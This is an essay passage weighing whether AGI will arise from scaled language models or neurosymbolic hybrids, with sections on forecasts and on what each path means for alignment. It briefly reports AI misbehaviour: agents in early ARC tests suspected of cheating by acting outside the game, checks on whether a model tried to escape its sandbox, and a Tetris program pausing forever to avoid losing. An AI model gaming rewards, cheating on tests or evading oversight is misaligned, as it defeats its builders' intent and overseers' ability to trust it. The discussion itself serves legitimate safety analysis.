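Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, has a more technical objection to hybrids. In AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, he said that logic-based models of reasoning are discrete and "therefore incompatible with gradient-based learning". In *Neurosymbolic AI*, the magazine article, he explained that training requires nearly every part of a system to be differentiable, so that output errors can be used to correct earlier parameters. Asked whether networks need a special mechanism for symbols, he answered "Absolutely not!"

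Suppose a network outputs 2.7 and a symbolic component rounds it to 3. Changing the output to 2.71 still gives 3, so the final error doesn't change. The slope is therefore zero, and gradient descent can't use the error to adjust the network.

Reinforcement learning offers a way round this. Suppose a network chooses the instruction "mirror" with probability p and "slide" with probability 1 − p, and only "mirror" passes the checker. The average reward is then

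p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Although the two instructions are discrete, p changes smoothly with the network's parameters, so gradient descent can increase it without a slope through the checker. AlphaProof learned from Lean this way, and language models can learn to use an interpreter the same way. The method is less efficient than ordinary training because one pass or fail carries much less information than a slope through the whole system. LeCun's objection therefore gives good reason to expect that some hybrids will take a lot of compute to train, but it doesn't show that symbols and gradient descent cannot work together.

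Browning and LeCun also argue, without relying on slopes, that networks can learn to manipulate symbols and that forcing all reasoning through a module designed by people would create a bottleneck. The success of reasoning models supports the first point. The second applies to a compulsory symbolic module, but much less to an interpreter that a model can bypass when it isn't useful. Neither point supports the narrow thesis, and the same essay rejects the idea that scaling alone can produce human-like intelligence.

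Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, replied that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He distinguished how a system arises from how it works. He also pointed out that LeCun's position had changed. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had called for operations on large vectors to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols. In 2022 Browning and LeCun wrote that everyone in deep learning agreed symbol manipulation was necessary for human-like AI.

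Marcus had allowed that a neural network might learn to manipulate symbols. His *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) separates "eliminative connectionism", which tries to do without symbol manipulation, from "implementational connectionism", in which a network performs it. A reasoning model that follows and revises explicit rules arguably belongs to the second category, so it could support Marcus's view of how intelligence works. But he had thought a system was unlikely to learn symbol manipulation that wasn't built in, and in 2022 he saw no reliable sign of it in the networks of the time. The method that produced the reasoning models therefore supports LeCun's position and the broad prosaic thesis.

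### What the bitter lesson rules out

The Claude Code team keeps a framed copy of *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) on its wall. In this essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. He says that building in such knowledge helps at first, but progress later levels off and a more general method overtakes it. He gives examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

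Supporters of larger neural networks often cite Sutton's essay, but it praises search as well as learning. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and Sutton notes that learning played little part in it. In Go, search and learning from self-play succeeded together, and AlphaZero is an almost perfect example of what he recommends.

Sutton has more recently sounded less favourable to hybrids. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a reprint of a November 2025 article in *Nature*, quotes him saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Read alongside the essay, this is an objection to hand-crafting. Search over symbols is still search, and Sutton explicitly wanted AI to have general methods for discovering things itself.

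The lesson therefore counts against some hybrids much more than others. Wind's 42 image functions for the 2020 ARC contest and AlexNot's pattern matchers contain knowledge that people worked out for one kind of puzzle. Cyc, which began in 1984, also contains knowledge that people worked out, in more than 25 million statements and rules meant to express common sense. People also wrote Lean's kernel and the Python interpreter, but these contain no strategy for proving a particular theorem or solving a particular puzzle. A program synthesizer that learned its own primitives would fit the essay well. Chollet's plan conflicts with it only to the extent that people must supply the primitives.

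Hybrids with built-in structure can still be very efficient. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, used a neural network to recognize objects and a symbolic program to reason about how they were arranged. According to Scientific American, a network alone needed 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy. The hybrid needed a tenth as many to do the same, and reached 92 percent with 7,000. Marcus cites a similar result from researchers at Tufts University, who gave a robot a Tower of Hanoi task with blocks. Their hybrid succeeded 95 percent of the time with three blocks, compared with 34 percent for the best neural system. With four blocks, which it had not practised on, it succeeded 78 percent of the time, while the neural systems failed completely.

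Both results are impressive, but Sutton would also expect them at an early stage, because the designers knew what kind of reasoning the task required. Marcus acknowledges that the Tufts system was built for its purpose and that a general system would have to create the structure it needed. Sutton's argument also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. Human knowledge may be worth using in a robot with a small battery or a laboratory with little data, even if a more general method would eventually do better.

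### When a method becomes "existing"

The prosaic side also has a problem with definitions. Both theses are about methods that already exist, but new methods appear every year and soon become familiar. If "existing" always expands to include them, neither thesis can turn out to be false.

Let K(t) be the set of AI methods known at date t. A thesis fixed to that date is the prediction that K(t) is enough for AGI. Since researchers rarely forget a useful method, K(2020) includes K(2016), and K(2026) includes both. A thesis with a later date therefore rules out less. If somebody builds an AGI at date A, they must know how to use every method in it, so all of those methods belong to K(A). A thesis whose date moves forward to A is therefore true whatever methods the AGI uses.

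Rodionov's agent for ARC-AGI-3 uses a reasoning model to write an executable model of each game. If a system of this design became an AGI, the choice of date would strongly affect the verdict of a strict judge who required every important component to have existed in working form at that date.

| Date of the thesis | Important components still missing | Strict verdict on "existing methods are enough" |
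|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Transformers, language models that write useful programs, and reinforcement learning on written reasoning | Refuted |
| 2020 | Language models that write programs reliably, and reinforcement learning on written reasoning | Refuted, but by a smaller gap |
| 2026 | None | Confirmed |

Christiano's wording is more lenient because it leaves the details open, so the agent would probably pass at all three dates. But with wording this lenient, someone who counts the transformer, code-writing models and rewarded reasoning all as details should name something that would not be a detail. A reasonable candidate would be a new general principle for improving programs step by step, of the kind Ndea hopes to find.

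The wording of the narrow thesis has changed since 2022, when Marcus argued against scaling as people then understood it, which meant more data and computation for a model's initial training. The base models' poor scores on ARC-AGI-1 suggest that he was right about that version. The narrow thesis examined here also includes reinforcement learning on reasoning, so it is a later and weaker claim. A defender who adopted it only after seeing o3's results could not claim to have predicted them.

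The fair cutoff date depends on whose prediction is being judged. Christiano's should be judged by what was known in 2016. Someone who makes a prediction in December 2026 can include all the methods known by then, as long as the cutoff stays fixed when new methods appear.

### When every program is symbolic

"Neurosymbolic" can be applied just as broadly. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines the field as combining the neural and symbolic traditions "for added value", and symbolic methods as those based on explicit symbol manipulation. Marcus writes that all the world's software relies on symbol manipulation. Every artificial neural network runs on software, so carelessly combining these statements would make every network neurosymbolic.

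Marcus calls GPT-2, from 2019, a pure language model, but suspects that GPT-4 was not pure because it may have used symbolic filters to block unwanted text. Yet GPT-2 also needed an ordinary program to call it for each new fragment of text and to decide when to stop. That program is a deterministic loop around a network, much like the one Marcus admired in Claude Code, so if the loop makes Claude Code neurosymbolic, GPT-2 was neurosymbolic too.

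With a definition this wide, any AGI would vindicate neurosymbolic AI, just as any AGI would vindicate a prosaic thesis with a moving date. The words "for added value" suggest a better rule, which is to count a symbolic component only if it does part of the problem-solving the network would otherwise have to do. This rule would include an interpreter that multiplies large numbers or tests a candidate program, but not a password check or a menu. Claude Code would then be neurosymbolic when its model solves a problem by running code, but most of its half-million lines probably wouldn't count.

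The table applies these narrower definitions to each of the four kinds of hybrid, assuming a system of that kind reached AGI. For the broad thesis, it uses Christiano's 2016 date and his allowance for undiscovered details. For the narrow thesis, it uses the later wording, which includes reinforcement learning on reasoning.

| Kind of hybrid | Broad thesis | Narrow thesis | Standard behind the verdict |
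|---|---|---|---|
| A neural network guides a symbolic engine | Supported, if the network holds most of what the system learns and extending the method to new domains takes no new idea | Refuted on the strict reading if the system cannot reach AGI without the engine | Ingredient and learning tests for the broad thesis; removal test for the narrow one |
| A language model writes programs for a computer to check | Supported, if networks still do most of the lasting learning | Supported on the loose reading; refuted on the strict one if the model cannot reach AGI without an interpreter | Learning test for the broad thesis; removal test, and whether tools count as part of the model, for the narrow one |
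| A language model searches within its own reasoning | Supported | Supported on both readings | Learning test for the broad thesis; counting reinforcement learning on reasoning as scaling for the narrow one |
| A program search learns without gradient descent | Counts against it, without disproving it | Counts against it, without disproving it | Learning test, and whether deep learning reaches the same level soon afterwards |

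## What the sorting changes for forecasts and alignment work

Forecasters already put probabilities on the two prosaic theses, and those numbers depend on the same definitions as the dispute over credit.

### One forecast with several probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that scaled-up language models reach AGI first, 30 percent that a hybrid does and 20 percent that something else does. The broad thesis then has a probability of 80 percent if the forecaster counts hybrids as deep learning extended by known methods, but 50 percent if hybrids count as the kind of breakthrough that is unnecessary according to the thesis. Either way, the forecaster expects the same systems in the same years and would place the same bets on chip sales or benchmark scores.

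The jump is so large because "hybrid" is a single category here. Suppose the 30 percent consists of 10 percentage points for a network that guides a symbolic engine, 15 for a language model that cannot reach AGI without an interpreter, and 5 for program learning without gradient descent. Models that search within their own reasoning are already in the first 50 percent. If networks do most of the lasting learning in the first two hybrids, and extending them takes no new idea, the broad thesis gets 50 + 10 + 15 = 75 percent. The narrow thesis gets 65 percent on the loose reading and 50 percent on the strict one.

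The theses are about which methods are enough to reach AGI, but these figures only cover which design arrives first. Even if a hybrid arrived first, language models might have reached AGI a year later. If the forecaster thinks this would be true in a fifth of the cases where something else comes first, the probability of the strict narrow thesis rises from 50 to 60 percent, again with no change in what the forecaster expects to happen.

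### What the AAAI survey asked

A well-known survey has the same ambiguity. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research, and 76 percent of them thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67 percent of the respondents were academics and 19 percent worked for companies.

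The survey's wording covers all current approaches, and the AAAI report interprets the answers as doubts about whether "current machine learning paradigms are sufficient", which is closer to the broad thesis than to the narrow one. Some readers nonetheless took the result as a verdict on language models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* makes that claim in its title, and *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* cites the survey as evidence that most experts share Chollet's view of them.

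It is unclear whether hybrids count as current approaches. AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof were already public, so a respondent could reasonably have included them. But "scaling up" suggests making existing systems bigger, and someone who expected AGI to come from joining a language model to a better program search might have answered "unlikely". For example, a respondent who thought AGI had a 20 percent chance of coming from language models, 60 percent from hybrids and 20 percent from everything else would answer "unlikely" if they excluded hybrids and "likely" if they included them. In the first case, their answer would fall in the same group as that of someone who thinks AGI is impossible.

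The result is still good evidence that most of these researchers rejected the narrow thesis in early 2025, since anyone who doubted that scaling any current approach would work must also have doubted that scaling language models would. It is much weaker evidence about the broad thesis. It also doesn't mean the respondents put the chance of success at 24 percent. If all 475 had put it at 30 percent, all of them could have answered "unlikely".

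The survey is also old for this field. Top scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen from a few percent to more than 90 percent. The same question would mean something different in a new survey, because "current" would now include the methods behind that improvement.

### Chollet's forecasts

Chollet doubts that scaling is enough to reach AGI, but he still expects it fairly soon. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents the remark as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in large language models. In 2026 Chollet predicted AGI in about 2030, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7. Taken literally, the two statements imply that AGI would have arrived between 2020 and 2025 if OpenAI had not delayed it, so the 2024 remark makes more sense as a complaint about research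 priorities than as a forecast.

The benchmark schedule is consistent with 2030. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. If it kept releasing one version a year, as it did in 2025 and 2026, versions 6 and 7 would follow in 2029 and 2030.

GPT-6 Astra's result in September 2026 surprised Chollet. In a post quoted in an online discussion started by intenex, he recalled that when ARC-AGI-3 launched, he expected a leading model to saturate it in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. It took six months, which he called "about 2x faster than I anticipated". Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he brought his AGI forecast forward, but neither the article nor the quoted post gives a new date. The factor of two applies to one benchmark, so it doesn't justify halving the time remaining until 2030.

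ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. After Astra's result, Mike Knoop wrote that by this standard "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough can still expect AGI soon if the breakthrough seems close. If the chance of finding the missing idea is 20 percent a year, the chance of finding it within five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If AI doubles the pace of research, so that five years bring ten years' progress, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The discoverers would also have large data centres to scale up the idea, although they might need years to make it work well.

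One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* took OpenAI's release of o1 as a sign that leading laboratories can change their methods when existing ones bring diminishing returns. This is some evidence for a short wait, but o1 was a language model trained with reinforcement learning, a much smaller change than the new learning method Ndea is looking for.

Conversely, a person could accept the broad thesis and still not expect AGI until 2050, because they think the necessary computing power will take that long to become affordable. The probability someone assigns to either thesis is therefore a poor guide to their timeline.

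### Why alignment work might carry over

To decide what alignment researchers should work on, Christiano defined prosaic AGI as AGI that needs no qualitatively new ideas about intelligence. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want. He argued that work on the prosaic case would be useful even if AGI turned out differently, because its builders would probably still use many of the same techniques. If those techniques caused alignment problems, somebody would have to solve them in either case.

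Christiano also put an upper limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing the details in advance. If every possible design needs a completely different alignment method, and the most likely design has probability p, researchers who work only on that design have a chance p of being right. Knowing the answer beforehand would therefore make their work at most 1/p times as effective. Christiano had details such as network architecture in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to the forecaster's choice between language models, hybrids and everything else. If language models have a probability of 50 percent, advance knowledge would at most double the value of the work. That is reassuring about wasted effort but much less so about safety, because the researchers would still have a 50 percent chance of being unprepared.

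Another of Christiano's arguments looks weaker than it did in 2016. He argued that alignment research matters most if powerful AI arrives soon, and that an early AGI is much more likely to be prosaic. Chollet forecasts an early AGI built with a new method, and AI that speeds up research makes that combination more plausible.

### Which hybrids still contain a network with uncertain aims

Christiano's main worry was reinforcement learning. Developers can use it to train a system to maximize something easy to measure, such as profit, but in 2016 he saw no way to use it to make a system carry out human wishes. Developers also can't tell what a network is aiming for from a high training score, because networks with different aims can behave identically on the training tasks.

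AlphaProof contains a network trained in this way, but its symbolic engine limits the damage, because any proof that Lean accepts is valid whatever the network's aims. In a system that planned actions in the world, however, the engine might guarantee only that each step was possible, while the network judged which plans were good. A wide search would then tend to find bad plans that the network rated highly. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets the network's highest rating. A system that considers ten plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding one, while a system that considers a million will find about 100. Alignment work on trained networks carries over to this kind of hybrid, and the search makes that work more important.

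A language model that writes programs also contains such a network, but people can read some of what it has worked out. In an ARC Prize test, Astra could run code while playing a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote separate files for navigation, combat and the patrols' movements, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. An engineer could open the patrol file to see where Astra expected the patrols to go. People can also read the game programs that models write in Schema, the harness of Zeng and colleagues.

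A program that accurately models guards reveals little about how the network will use it. Rodionov suspected that agents in early tests cheated by acting outside the game, and reading their models of the game would not have exposed this. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of its sandbox, but it based this finding on Astra's behavior, not on the game programs.

Models that search in their own reasoning may leave even less to read. Astra's notes are fairly clear, but ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves between moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes the symbolic models in Astra's notes as a vindication, but says that not knowing how the system works makes him less confident about what it can do and what new risks it might bring.

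Only program learning without gradient descent could remove the trained network altogether. AlexNot has no trained network, and Case and Danger describe its reasoning as "100% human-readable". They argue that more symbolic AI could improve security. Ndea's plan keeps a network to guide the search, so a little of the old uncertainty would remain. If two programs fit all the available data but differ on new cases, the network could determine which the search finds first.

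### When a readable program is too long to understand

AlexNot's programs are short because they describe small puzzles and simple equations. A program for an AGI might be far too long for anyone to understand. Chollet thinks 10,000 lines might be enough, and a person reading 200 lines an hour could finish those in 50 hours. But the program would operate on a large knowledge base. If the knowledge base were ten million lines long, reading it would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

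Reading every line would not be enough either, because two rules that are harmless separately may cause trouble together, and a thousand rules form 499,500 pairs. Human review is already a bottleneck for ordinary software. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an Ars Technica report on a study in which human review used up the efficiency gains from AI coding agents. Programs found by a search for short descriptions could be even harder to review, because they may lack the names and comments that programmers write for one another.

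Exact programs still have an advantage over neural networks, because a computer can often prove properties of them without anyone reading them in full. For example, engineers could prove that a control program never opens two valves at once. But somebody has to state the property first, and "never deceives its users" is much harder to define formally than a rule about valves.

### Byrnes on a different learning algorithm

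The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a new learning algorithm would bring different alignment problems, even if it still counted as machine learning. The "brain-like AGI" he expects in *Foom & Doom 2* would be more like MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game, than like a language model.

Byrnes's argument starts from his view that language models get their abilities mostly by imitating human text. He illustrates this with invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained network might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Training on text raises this to 0.1 percent, and the later stages, including reinforcement learning, raise it to 30 percent. Text training therefore accounts for about 156 doublings of the probability, and the later stages for only about eight.

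Imitation also gives a model human habits, which Byrnes thinks is why current language models mostly seem nice. A brain-like AGI would get its aims from rewards instead. Seeing a man queue for ice cream would teach it that queuing leads to ice cream, but would not make it want to queue or follow the social rules about queues. Byrnes expects such a system to treat people as a resource to exploit unless its designers can write a reward function that makes kindness rewarding in itself, which nobody yet knows how to do.

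Reward functions are written in code, so Byrnes also expects more systems to follow their instructions literally in ways that defeat the purpose. For instance, one game-playing program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game indefinitely.

On this view, a language model that writes programs keeps the habits it learned from people, whatever tools it uses. A more general system trained like AlphaZero, without human examples, would lack those habits. An AGI descended from AlexNot would lack them too, and it might pursue a badly written goal even if it were perfectly readable. Reasoning models are in between, and Byrnes says concern about them should grow as reinforcement learning contributes more of their ability.

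Byrnes and Christiano disagree less than their terms suggest. Brain-like AGI would fail the ingredient test, but in 2016 Christiano thought developers would most likely use reinforcement learning to train a superhuman prosaic AGI. He worried that they could reward only what was easy to measure. Research on that problem would also apply to Byrnes's AGI, but methods that rely on a model having learned from human text might not. One such method is to give the model instructions in plain English and trust it to interpret them sensibly.

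The main weakness of Byrnes's argument is that he is predicting the character of a system nobody has built. Whoever builds it might start from a language model, as the builders of many hybrids already do, and so bring back the imitation he expects to disappear.
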